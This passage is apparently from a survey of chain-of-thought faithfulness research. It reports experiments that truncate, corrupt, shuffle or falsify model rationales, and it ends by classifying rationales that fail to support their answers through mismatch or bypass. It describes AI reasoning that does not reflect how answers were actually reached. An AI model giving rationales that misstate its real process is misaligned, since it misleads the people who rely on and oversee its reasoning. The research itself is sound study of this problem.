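In the mathematics tests, the model did not need the demonstrations because it already knew the task. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead studied tasks where the rule appears only in the demonstrations, such as translating into an invented language or transforming a grid of symbols. The demonstrations were input-output pairs without rationales. Across 16 models and nine datasets, models scored an average of 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered directly than when they wrote a rationale first.

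Part of the reason is the distance between the demonstrations and the answer. When the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Moving the model's rationale before the demonstrations raised accuracy, though not to the level of direct answering. Distance can't be the whole reason, because on two of the datasets the models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning.

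The models were also bad at stating the rule. On MiniSCAN, one of the invented languages, they scored 16.65% when they wrote rationales. But the share of cases in which they both stated the correct rule and could apply it when it was given to them was only 5.32%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many right answers came from an unwritten process similar to direct answering. That is plausible, but the researchers tested the two skills separately, so the figures don't show what produced the answer in any particular response.

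### Shuffled demonstrations on current models

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have tested a current frontier model on chain-of-thought demonstrations with questions, rationales or answers moved between them. Cheng and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. *EffiReason-Bench (2025)* has a similar design, in that it deletes, repeats or reorders steps inside the demonstrations and on some tasks replaces words like "therefore" with "however", but it doesn't pair a rationale with another problem's answer.

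The gap is understandable, since OpenAI also advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models, and few people would now write the prompts that such a test would corrupt. Researchers have instead begun to alter what the model writes. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), for example, shuffles finished rationales.

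## Changing the model's own rationale and its stated answer

Altering the demonstrations tests only indirectly how a model uses its own rationale. The direct test, described in the first section, changes the model's rationale and keeps the prompt the same. Several later versions build on one that Anthropic published in 2023.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted to know whether rationales are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the answer. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 rationales per question, about four sentences long on average, and a further prompt asked for the single most likely answer. The researchers then changed the rationales in four ways:

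- Truncation: they cut the rationale after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer straight away.
- Inserted mistakes: they replaced one sentence with a faulty version, and the model wrote the rest of the rationale before answering.
- Paraphrase: a language model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning, and the tested model continued from there.
- Filler text: rows of dots replaced the whole rationale.

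Filler text didn't improve accuracy over answering without a rationale, so the model didn't benefit merely from having more text to process. Paraphrasing the rationale left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all tasks, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording. The effects of truncating the rationale and of adding mistakes to it varied widely between tasks. In the table, scores for these two changes range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the change altered the answer more often.

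| Task | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
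| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. The accuracy gain from rationales was a poor predictor of how often they changed the answer. On LogiQA, for example, rationales often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

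The low scores at the bottom of the table are hard to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model was wrong 4% of the time with a rationale and 4% without one, so the two answers could differ in at most 8% of cases. The imaginary calculator from the first section would also score low on sums it could solve without writing, even though it always reports the result in its text. An unchanged answer after truncation shows that the model didn't need the missing sentences, but it may still use them when they are present.

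Inserting mistakes tests this better, because the rationale is still present but leads to a different answer. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly carried the mistake forward, working out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and choosing 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say it picked the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

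If the answer stays the same after a mistake is planted in the rationale, the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it in later steps, so the answer could still depend on the rationale. *RFEval* (2026), a set of tests that plant flawed reasoning in reasoning models' responses, therefore counts open corrections as faithful but not silent ones.

### Model size

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each gave the same answer with and without a rationale. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the two answers matched more often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. They concluded that larger and more capable models write less faithful rationales on most of these tasks.

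Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison with three families of open models and found similar patterns in some of them. But they noticed that weak models often favoured one letter whatever the question, which made their answers agree for a trivial reason. After they corrected for this, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the measure, compared with 2.5% before. A model that is usually right both times will usually give the same answer both times, so the measure may reflect ability more than faithfulness.

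### Four causal structures

The prompt could also affect a model's answer directly, rather than through the rationale. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested for both routes in four models and six tasks. They call everything before the rationale the instruction and distinguish four structures.

| Structure | What the answer depends on | Model-task pairs, out of 24 |
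|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The rationale, but not directly the instruction | 4 |
| Common cause | The instruction, which also produces the rationale | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither, so the model answers from the bare question or at random | 5 |

They first kept the instruction fixed and replaced the model's rationale with a correct or corrupted one. In mathematics, they corrupted the rationale by replacing its numbers with random digits, and in logic, by negating the last third of its statements. Then they kept the rationale fixed and changed the instruction by rewording it or adding a false hint, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

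On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 behaved like a causal chain. It scored 74.2% with its own rationales, 100% with correct ones and 1.8% with corrupted ones, while changing the instruction made almost no difference. On long-number addition, its behavior looked like common cause. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% whichever rationale the model received, but fell to 22.8% with a false hint.

These labels depend on statistical significance, not effect size, so they are less firm than they look. With the model's own rationales, a false hint lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on 204 logic problems from FOLIO and by 1.7 points on 600 problems from ProofWriter. Only the smaller drop was statistically significant, which is partly why GPT-3.5 was labelled a causal chain on FOLIO but not on ProofWriter.

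Bao and colleagues also checked how often rationales and answers disagreed in ordinary responses. The table gives each kind of mismatch as a share of all responses.

| Task | Wrong rationale, right answer: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Right rationale, wrong answer: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 64.8% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-digit multiplication | 0.4% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 16.6% |
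| GSM8K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProofWriter | 28.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FOLIO | 12.5% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LogiQA | 11.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

On addition, GPT-4's steps were wrong in 74.6% of cases, yet it gave the right sum in nearly all of them. Both models could add six-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing any steps, so they had another way to reach the answer. In multiplication, the rationales listed the partial products but not their total. The models left some out or added them up wrongly, but a model that makes these mistakes is still using its rationale.

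The perfect score on GSM8K leaves some doubt about whether the model used the reasoning in the rationale. A correct solution to a word problem normally ends with the answer, and replacing the numbers at random changes that final number too. A model that only copied the last number would also score 100% with correct rationales and almost 0% with corrupted ones. On multiplication, where the rationale didn't contain the final result, correct rationales raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.4% to 63.8%.

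Another of their experiments connects the two causal questions. With two demonstrations in the prompt, changing GPT-3.5's rationale shifted its accuracy by 25.1 points on average, compared with 20.8 without demonstrations. The effect of changing the instruction fell from 12.2 to 5.9 points. Using four or eight demonstrations did not increase the rationale's effect further. The results varied between tasks, but they are some direct evidence that demonstrations affect how a model gets from its rationale to its answer.

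### The answer statement

Lanham and colleagues mention a related problem in a footnote. They didn't paraphrase complete rationales because the model nearly always stated its answer near the end, so it would have given the same answer after any paraphrase.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much a stated answer at the end of a rationale can distort a test. Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters had to give the final answer to GSM8K questions after receiving complete, correct rationales that ended with a sentence like "The answer is 39". Garcia then corrupted the first, middle or last third of each rationale by swapping operators, adding one to the numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". A second version of the test left out the answer statement. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

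| Rationale | Accuracy with answer statement | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact steps | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third corrupted | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third corrupted | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third of the rationale lowered accuracy by 76 points when the rationale contained an answer statement and by only 4 points when it didn't. The corruption also changes the answer statement, for example from "The answer is 39" to "The answer is 40", so a model that simply repeats the statement will be wrong however sound the other steps are. The 76-point drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model relies mostly on the final steps.

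Without the stated answer, damaging any third of the rationale lowered accuracy only slightly, although the model could solve only 6% of the problems from the question alone. It presumably reconstructed the damaged part from the question and the remaining steps.

Garcia describes this as a comparison on the same 300 problems, but the detailed tables list only 100 for the version with answer statements. A 76-point loss is far too large to be chance with either sample size. A bigger concern is that some tests replaced the answer statement with a filler sentence. After the filler "Let me verify this computation", Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. In another test without answer statements, accuracy was only 58%, so models can't always recover the answer from the steps. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the set-up, since removing answer statements changed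 little in other 2026 tests, which used scrambled rationales.

The same method gave the opposite result on 60 artificial problems whose rationales introduce the necessary quantities at the start and never state the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on these problems fell from 80% to 3.3% when Garcia corrupted the first third of the rationale, but only to 70% when the last third was corrupted. On competition problems from MATH, corrupting the last third cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 69% to 6% when that third contained a boxed answer, but only from 54% to 51% without the box.

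Garcia presents the GSM8K result as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' method, which isn't quite right. Lanham and colleagues didn't use GSM8K, and after inserting a mistake they had the model regenerate the rest of the rationale, including the answer statement. Their truncation test is more exposed to the problem, because cutting the last sentence usually removes the stated answer.

### Correct steps with a wrong answer statement

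In Garcia's most direct test, the steps and the stated answer disagree. For the problem about Leah's chocolates, the prompt would contain the question, the correct steps 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39, and then "The answer is 41". If the model answers 41, it has followed the stated answer. If it answers 39, it has relied on the steps or solved the problem from the question. If it gives any other number, it has done neither successfully.

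| Model | Correct from question alone | Correct with intact rationale | Correct with wrong statement | Followed wrong statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 8% | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | 85% | 39% | 30% |
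| Qwen3-14B | 7.5% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27% | 100% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Most models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong statement in 63% to 100% of cases, although Phi-3-mini did so in 47%. The effect was weaker in larger models and almost absent at 32 billion parameters. But size isn't the only influence, since the three 14-billion-parameter models ranged from 6% to 48%.

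The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B overstates the contrast with the largest model. It comes from prompts with a more strongly worded answer statement, and the scoring ignored stray minus signs. With the plain wording, the figure for the Qwen2.5 models still fell steeply with size, from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Garcia tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the frontier models of 2026.

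A further experiment crossed correct and wrong steps with correct and wrong statements. These are the shares of correct answers.

| Steps | Statement | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia concludes that the statement matters far more than the steps, which is true but a little one-sided. The estimate that the steps change accuracy by only 1 to 5 points comes from prompts with correct statements, where a model can score almost perfectly by copying the statement. When the statement was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger one. The models therefore did use the steps, though they usually followed the statement when the two conflicted.

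Where the wrong answer appears also matters. Moving it to a heading before the question cut how often Qwen2.5-7B followed it from 59% to 2%. The model may be giving extra weight to recent text, or it may have learned that a sentence beginning "The answer is" contains what the user wants. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong statement even more often, in 90% of cases, before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training isn't the main cause. The effect also occurs when the answers are words rather than numbers. Qwen2.5-3B followed the wrong statement 76% of the time on 150 common-sense questions.

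Reasoning models don't always adopt a conclusion from their own text. They write a long draft and then a separate response, which may contain further reasoning. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the conclusions of such drafts in six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The final answers often failed to match the edited conclusion, because the models reasoned further before answering. Xiong and colleagues point out that departing from the draft's conclusion may improve accuracy if the draft contains the right answer but ends with a wrong one.

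They also inserted misleading steps into the drafts, for example by relabelling the answer options. They counted a response as faithful if the model openly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. The average faithfulness rate on GPQA ranged from 46% to 58% across models. A misleading step usually had a more consistent effect when it was phrased as a change of mind than when it continued the reasoning.

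### Why the test needs a question-only control

If a model can solve Leah's problem without a rationale, an answer of 39 doesn't show whether it used the steps. It would give that answer whether the steps were correct, corrupted or missing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the false statement by checking it against the reasoning. Garcia therefore also gives each model the question with no rationale. Damaging the rationale can show which parts the model uses only if accuracy is clearly higher with a rationale than without one.

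The control matters most for Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 30 of the 100 problems from the question alone. On the other 70, it still gave the correct answer 92.9% of the time when the stated answer was wrong. It could not answer those questions directly, so it must have used the steps.

The same control would have helped interpret earlier results. Corrupting the steps had little effect on GPT-3.5's answers to addition problems, which is much less puzzling given that it got 96% of the six-digit sums right without any steps. The low scores on ARC Easy have a similar explanation.

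### Reading a rationale and writing one

In Garcia's tests with wrong statements, the model reads a finished rationale. In ordinary use, it has to write the answer statement itself. To see the difference, we can split the rationale r into the steps s and the answer statement t. When the model writes both,

P(s, t | X, q) = P(s | X, q) · P(t | X, q, s)

The second factor describes how the model gets from the steps to a stated answer. When the model reads a finished rationale, both s and t are already in the prompt, so the test measures P(a | X, q, s, t), the probability of a final answer given a statement that someone else supplied. A model could derive every statement carefully from its steps when writing and still repeat a false statement when reading. The imaginary calculator would do this if it always reported the last result on the page.

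To study the writing of rationales separately, Garcia stopped models partway through their own rationales and asked for the answer. Qwen2.5-3B was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete rationale. Of the problems each model eventually got right, Qwen2.5-3B could already answer only 3.5% after the first step, and Qwen2.5-7B only 4.1%.

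Fewer than 5% of the correct answers were available after a single step, so these models probably hadn't settled on an answer before writing steps to justify it. By the third step, though, the smaller model was already right about half as often as it was at the end. The result is also limited to problems that these models could hardly ever solve directly, and we shouldn't expect it on a benchmark like ARC Easy.

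Garcia took 147 correct rationales that Qwen2.5-3B had written, added a statement of a wrong answer to each, and had the model read them. It followed the wrong statement in 69% of cases, about as often as with rationales from the dataset. The difference between how the model behaves when reading and when writing therefore doesn't come from using other people's rationales.

### What a misplaced answer teaches

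This distinction suggests a new interpretation of why shuffling the answers in demonstrations cut text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith to 17.0%. The false statements were in the demonstrations, while the model wrote its own steps and statement for the test question. It can't have been wrong simply because it repeated a false statement about that question, so the shuffle must have changed what the model wrote.

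A misplaced answer could do this in two ways. The demonstrations no longer show that the answer should be the result of the steps, and they also give the model a pattern to imitate, in which the final number is unrelated to the working. A model that had learned in training to report its results might be little affected by the first problem but still copy the pattern.

A third set of demonstrations, with the answer statements deleted, would separate the two. Leah's demonstration would then end at 74 − 35 = 39, so it would show the model neither how to state an answer nor an unrelated number. After the model wrote its steps, a separate prompt could ask for the answer, as in the zero-shot method of Kojima and colleagues. For a fair comparison, the intact and shuffled versions would need the same procedure, which would mean recording the model's own answer statement and removing it before the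 separate prompt.

That prompt should contain only the test question and the model's steps, so that the model can't copy the habit from the demonstrations. If accuracy after shuffled answers rose to the level of the other two versions, the steps must have been sound, and the harm must have come from the final statement. If accuracy stayed low, the shuffle had damaged the steps as well. Comparing each recorded statement with the last result in the steps would show how often the model had ended on an unrelated number.

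## Scrambling a finished rationale

Shuffling a rationale's text changes its order but keeps its content, unlike inserting mistakes or false answer statements. Shuffling therefore tests whether a model reading the rationale has to follow the argument from step to step. Several groups ran such tests in 2026 on rationales that a model had already finished.

### Sentences, words and three-word blocks

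Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a rationale for each question. They then placed the rationale in an answering model's conversation as if that model had written it, and asked for the answer. They used Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models in eight pairings, some with the same model in both roles. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), LogiQA and MedQA (medical exam questions). Because each rationale stays fixed, any difference in accuracy comes from how the answering model reads it.

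These are the results for one pairing on 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions. The last column gives the share of the rationale's 34.3-point benefit that remains.

| Text the model read | Accuracy | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9% | 0% |
| Words shuffled | 69.6% | 57% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 83% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 98% |
| Intact rationale | 84.2% | 100% |

Shuffling the rationale's sentences reduced the number of correct answers by only about ten out of 1,500 questions. Even with its words in random order, the rationale raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. The other pairings and datasets showed the same pattern, though the size of the gain varied.

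For the three-word version, the researchers cut the text into consecutive blocks of three words and shuffled the blocks. The steps "32 + 42 = 74. 74 − 35 = 39." would become the blocks "32 + 42", "= 74. 74", "− 35 =" and "39.", in random order. To measure how much such blocks help, Wang and Wei define gap recovery for blocks of n words:

GR(n) = (accuracy with n-word blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

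With the figures above,

GR(3) = (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7 / 13.9 ≈ 0.63

Three-word blocks therefore recover 63% of the gain from keeping whole sentences intact rather than shuffling all the words. The half-recovery threshold, the smallest block size n (in words) that recovers at least half of this gain, was three words or fewer in most settings. Open-ended mathematics problems sometimes needed larger blocks, as expected when a single equation is five or more words long.

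Gap recovery is unreliable when shuffled sentences and shuffled words give similar accuracy, because its denominator is then small. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o-mini's gap recovery on LogiQA was 0.45 with two-word blocks, 0.26 with three-word blocks and 1.48 with twenty-word blocks. The last figure would mean that twenty-word blocks helped more than whole sentences, which is probably noise.

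### Simpler explanations

A model could do well on shuffled text just by finding a sentence like "The answer is C". Wang and Wei deleted such sentences, which made up roughly 3 to 11% of the words. Accuracy didn't measurably change on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, and it fell by about half a point on LogiQA. Their search relied on set phrases and may have missed some conclusions, so they also cut more and more text from the end. Accuracy declined smoothly, without the sudden drop expected if the model relied mostly on a closing summary.

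Another experiment altered the words that the rationale shares with the correct option. Deleting these words did little harm. Replacing them with words from a randomly chosen wrong option did more harm, but the model then picked that wrong option only about 6 to 8% of the time. So the model wasn't simply matching words in the rationale to words in the options.

Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no gain over no rationale at all. This rules out the topic as the source of the benefit, but an encyclopedia passage, unlike a rationale, isn't written to solve the question. Even without an answer statement, a medical rationale may reveal the answer in a phrase like "suggests pulmonary embolism". The controls show that the model needs text about the solution, but not whether it reasons from that text or just picks up an answer expressed in many places.

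Shuffling the question instead of the rationale hurt performance much more, and the model needed far longer blocks to recover. So although the model tolerates shuffled rationales, it is not indifferent to word order in general. The difference may arise because rationales tend to repeat their main points, while a question usually gives each detail only once.

Wang and Wei conclude that a finished rationale helps mainly through its words and their close neighbours, which they call local co-occurrence activation. As further evidence, they copied a model's internal activity from a run on three-word blocks into a run on shuffled words. Copying at layers 4 to 12 restored most of the lost preference for the correct answer, while copying at later layers restored much less. This suggests that the model uses short phrases early on, but a model that reads phrases first and then assembles them into an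 argument would presumably show the same result.

### Reasoning models on harder problems

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* extends the test to three large open models, each given its own long rationales. The problems came from AIME 2025, CodeElo (competitive programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The researchers made the models begin their responses with "Thus, the answer is" or, for programs, "Thus, the code is", because the models could otherwise solve the problem again. Given no rationale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.33% on AIME when it could write freely and 0% when it had to answer immediately.

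| Task | Model | No rationale | Intact | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00% | 78.00% | 78.00% | 77.67% |
| AIME | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.00% | 91.33% | 90.94% | 62.21% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00% | 88.67% | 89.67% | 89.67% |
| Code | OLMo-3.1-32B | 7.64% | 55.91% | 46.31% | 0.25% |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | 21.81% | 50.25% | 43.38% | 31.06% |
| Code | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00% | 63.48% | 61.03% | 27.21% |
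| Science | OLMo-3.1-32B | 35.86% | 58.08% | 55.56% | 47.98% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 44.44% | 71.21% | 71.21% | 55.56% |
| Science | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.97% | 78.79% | 78.79% | 69.70% |

On AIME, the models answered almost no problems correctly without a rationale, but the order of the rationale's lines made no real difference. OLMo and DeepSeek did just as well when all the words were in random order. Shuffling word fragments eliminated the benefit, and the three models scored 1.33%, 3.33% and 16.33%. Each AIME score covers 300 rationales but only 30 problems, so it is less precise than the number of rationales suggests.

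Shuffling lines lowered OLMo's score on code by almost 10 points and GPT-OSS's by nearly 7. The drop of under half a point reported in the paper's abstract holds for AIME but not for code. A rationale for a programming task may well contain a draft of the program, and reordering its lines changes the program. With the words shuffled, OLMo solved only 0.25% of the coding tasks, fewer than with no rationale.

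The answers also appear many times in these rationales. In the paper's one printed example, the answer, 70, appears seven times, mostly in short lines like "Thus answer 70." Shuffling the lines leaves these mentions intact, so the researchers masked the answer wherever it occurred. In some tests they also masked all the letters, leaving numbers and symbols. The scores below are for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME.

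| Rationale | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Answer masked | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| Letters masked | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| Letters and answer masked | 68.1% | 51.8% |

Masking the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model relied on finding it in the text, but it still solved most problems without it. In the printed example, "21 + 49" would remain, and the model would only have to add the two numbers.

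The last row is an exception to the paper's conclusion that order is unnecessary. When the model had neither words nor the answer, shuffling the lines lowered the score by 16 points. Words like "the required sum" presumably show what each number is for, so the order of the calculations matters more without them. Order seems to carry some of the same information as the wording, so a model can usually do without one if it has the other.

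### Reading out of order and writing in order

These results show that the content of a rationale can strongly affect the answer and that a reader often doesn't need its steps in order. They don't show that a model could write the steps in any order. If a rationale r has K steps, and there are no demonstrations, the probability of writing it is

P(r | q) = P(s₁ | q) · P(s₂ | q, s₁) · … · P(s_K | q, s₁, …, s_(K−1))

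When a model works through a problem in writing, each step depends on the ones before it. In the chocolates problem, the model needs 32 + 42 = 74 before it can write 74 − 35 = 39. Shuffling a finished rationale does not disrupt this process, since the model can read the two lines in either order once both are written.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* suggests that steps could be generated in parallel, although the researchers acknowledge that they tested only how models extract answers. For some tasks, parallel generation looks unlikely. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), open models had to multiply a long sequence of elements in each of three mathematical groups. For two of the groups, a shortcut could in theory give the product without written steps, but the models went through the sequence element by element in all three. Replacing their rationales with filler of the same length reduced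 every model to its baseline. The disordered demonstrations of 2022 also cast doubt on parallel generation, since text-davinci-002 solved fewer problems when it copied the disorder into its own steps.

### When a stated answer matters

Wang and Wei could delete answer statements with almost no loss, whereas Garcia's small models often followed a false statement against correct steps. These findings are compatible because deleting a statement is different from falsifying it, and none of Wang and Wei's main controls added a false statement like "The answer is C". When Garcia only deleted the statement, Qwen2.5-3B also lost almost nothing. A model may be able to find the answer elsewhere when the statement is missing, but still follow a false statement when there is one.

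Removing the sentence is also different from removing the number. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested the two separately in very small models on GSM8K. The models had already solved the problems with intact rationales. They then read altered versions and had to give the answer immediately after a marker.

| Rationale | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
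| Correct steps, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, correct answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Intact | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

The models' scores barely fell when the intermediate numbers were wrong, as long as the rationale still gave the correct final answer. When the final number was wrong, they did worse on the whole than when it was missing. So they could sometimes finish the calculation from the remaining steps, but didn't when there was a number to copy. Gemma's scores are low throughout because it handled this answer format poorly even when the rationale was intact.

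Copying also explains most of these models' apparent sensitivity to order. Shuffling the steps preserved 68 to 87% of the rationale's benefit. When Liu kept the step containing the answer at the end and shuffled the rest, 99% of the loss disappeared in Qwen and 93% in Llama. Nearly all of the loss had therefore come from moving the answer rather than from breaking up the argument.

Larger models copy wrong answers less often, but it's unclear how much less. Liu added a wrong number after the solution and found that Qwen2.5-7B gave it as the answer 9.5% of the time. Garcia found a rate of 59% for the same model with plain wording. The phrasing of the false answer may explain some of the gap. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B copied a wrong number 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed "Note:".

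GPT-OSS-120B's AIME accuracy stayed at 91.3% in one test that added the sentence "Thus answer: 123." to the rationale three times as often as the true answer appeared. But the rationale still contained the true answer, and 123 was unrelated to the problem, so this false answer was much easier to resist than a plausible number in place of the true one.

The kind of question probably matters as well as model size. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model only has to pick the one the rationale supports, and many parts of the rationale may support it. In arithmetic, the model has to produce an exact number, which may appear only once, near the end of the rationale.

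Models don't always tolerate shuffled steps outside arithmetic either. On a task of tracking objects that people swap, shuffling lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 88.7% to 58.5% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 71.9% to 35.9%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Liu had predicted such losses because these rationales have no final number to copy. Another reason may be that "Alice has the ball" can be true after one swap and false after the next, so a reader needs the order to know which line is current.

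### Rewarding sensitivity to order

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for a correct answer, whether or not the rationale contributed to it. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for rationales when shuffling their steps makes the answer less likely. It uses shuffling because truncating a rationale or inserting mistakes also changes its content.

For a rationale r and two scrambled versions r₁ and r₂, the score is

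F(r) = ℓ(r) − [ℓ(r₁) + ℓ(r₂)] / 2

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer, given the question and that version of the rationale. If the answer 39 has a probability of 0.9 after the original rationale, and 0.6 and 0.3 after two scrambled versions, F is about 0.75 in natural logarithms. If order makes no difference, F is 0. The method treats each line as a step, skips rationales with fewer than four steps, and searches for permutations that change the order substantially.

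The model writes eight responses to each training question. The method ranks only the correct ones by F and adds between −0.3 and +0.3 to their reward according to rank. The ranking is needed because using F directly gave worse results than rewarding correct answers alone.

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. With 100 questions for each, CRoS reached 46.8%, against 43.8% for the best rival method that also scores the rationale and 41.8% for rewarding correct answers alone. With 500 questions for each, the lead over rewarding correct answers alone shrank from 5 points to 1.3 (44.9% against 43.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, that lead was 1.7 points.

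The rationales improved somewhat. A measure that requires both a correct answer and reasoning that another model judged sound averaged 43.4% with CRoS and 41.4% with the correct-answer reward. When a planted hint turned a right answer into a wrong one, the CRoS model's rationale acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model and 18.8% after ordinary reward training. But the CRoS model also followed hints more often than any other model, and on three tests of questions that call for a refusal, it refused less often than the model trained only with the correct-answer reward.

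F has a serious weakness as a measure of support, because a rationale can support its answer and still score low. OLMo solved none of the AIME problems without a rationale and 78% with one, in either order, so its answers depended almost completely on the text. Scrambling may still have changed the answer's probability, so F need not have been exactly zero, but it would greatly understate this dependence. A rationale that lists four independent reasons for a conclusion would also score near zero, however good the reasons.

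A high score is ambiguous too, because Yu and colleagues calculate F with a frozen copy of the model from before training. F therefore reflects how the old model uses the rationale, and the model that wrote it may have used it differently. Probabilities can also be poor evidence about links between steps. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) used models' confidence to pick the best of ten rationales for each question, and shuffling the sentences first changed the average accuracy of the choice by at most just over 2 points. They proposed a score that, like F, isolates the links by subtraction, removing half the confidence each step receives on its own. Their text reports a small improvement, but their table shows lower accuracy than plain confidence on all five question sets.

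Finally, scrambling usually moves the answer line away from the end, which accounted for nearly all of the loss in Liu's Qwen and Llama models. Yu and colleagues found some evidence that the answer's position matters less for F. When they inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the rationale, F varied only between 0.07 and 0.12, while a truncation-based score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. However, the original steps stayed in place and may already have contained the answer. A stricter test would keep the answer line last, scramble everything else, and measure how much of F remained.

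## When the written reasoning does not support the answer

Zhang and colleagues warned that mismatched demonstrations might teach a model an illusion, "predicting answers without basis". The fault they found was easy to see because the bake-sale rationale broke off before it reached a result. But a rationale can also look sound throughout even though the answer does not depend on it. Later research has tried to find out how often this happens and whether it misleads readers.

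### Mismatch, bypass and omission

A rationale can fail to support its answer in three ways:

- Mismatch: the answer doesn't follow from the rationale. For the problem about Leah's chocolates, a model writes 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39, then answers 41.
- Bypass: the answer follows from the rationale, but the model reached it another way. A model that remembers the problem from its training data answers 39 from memory, and would have done so whatever steps it wrote.
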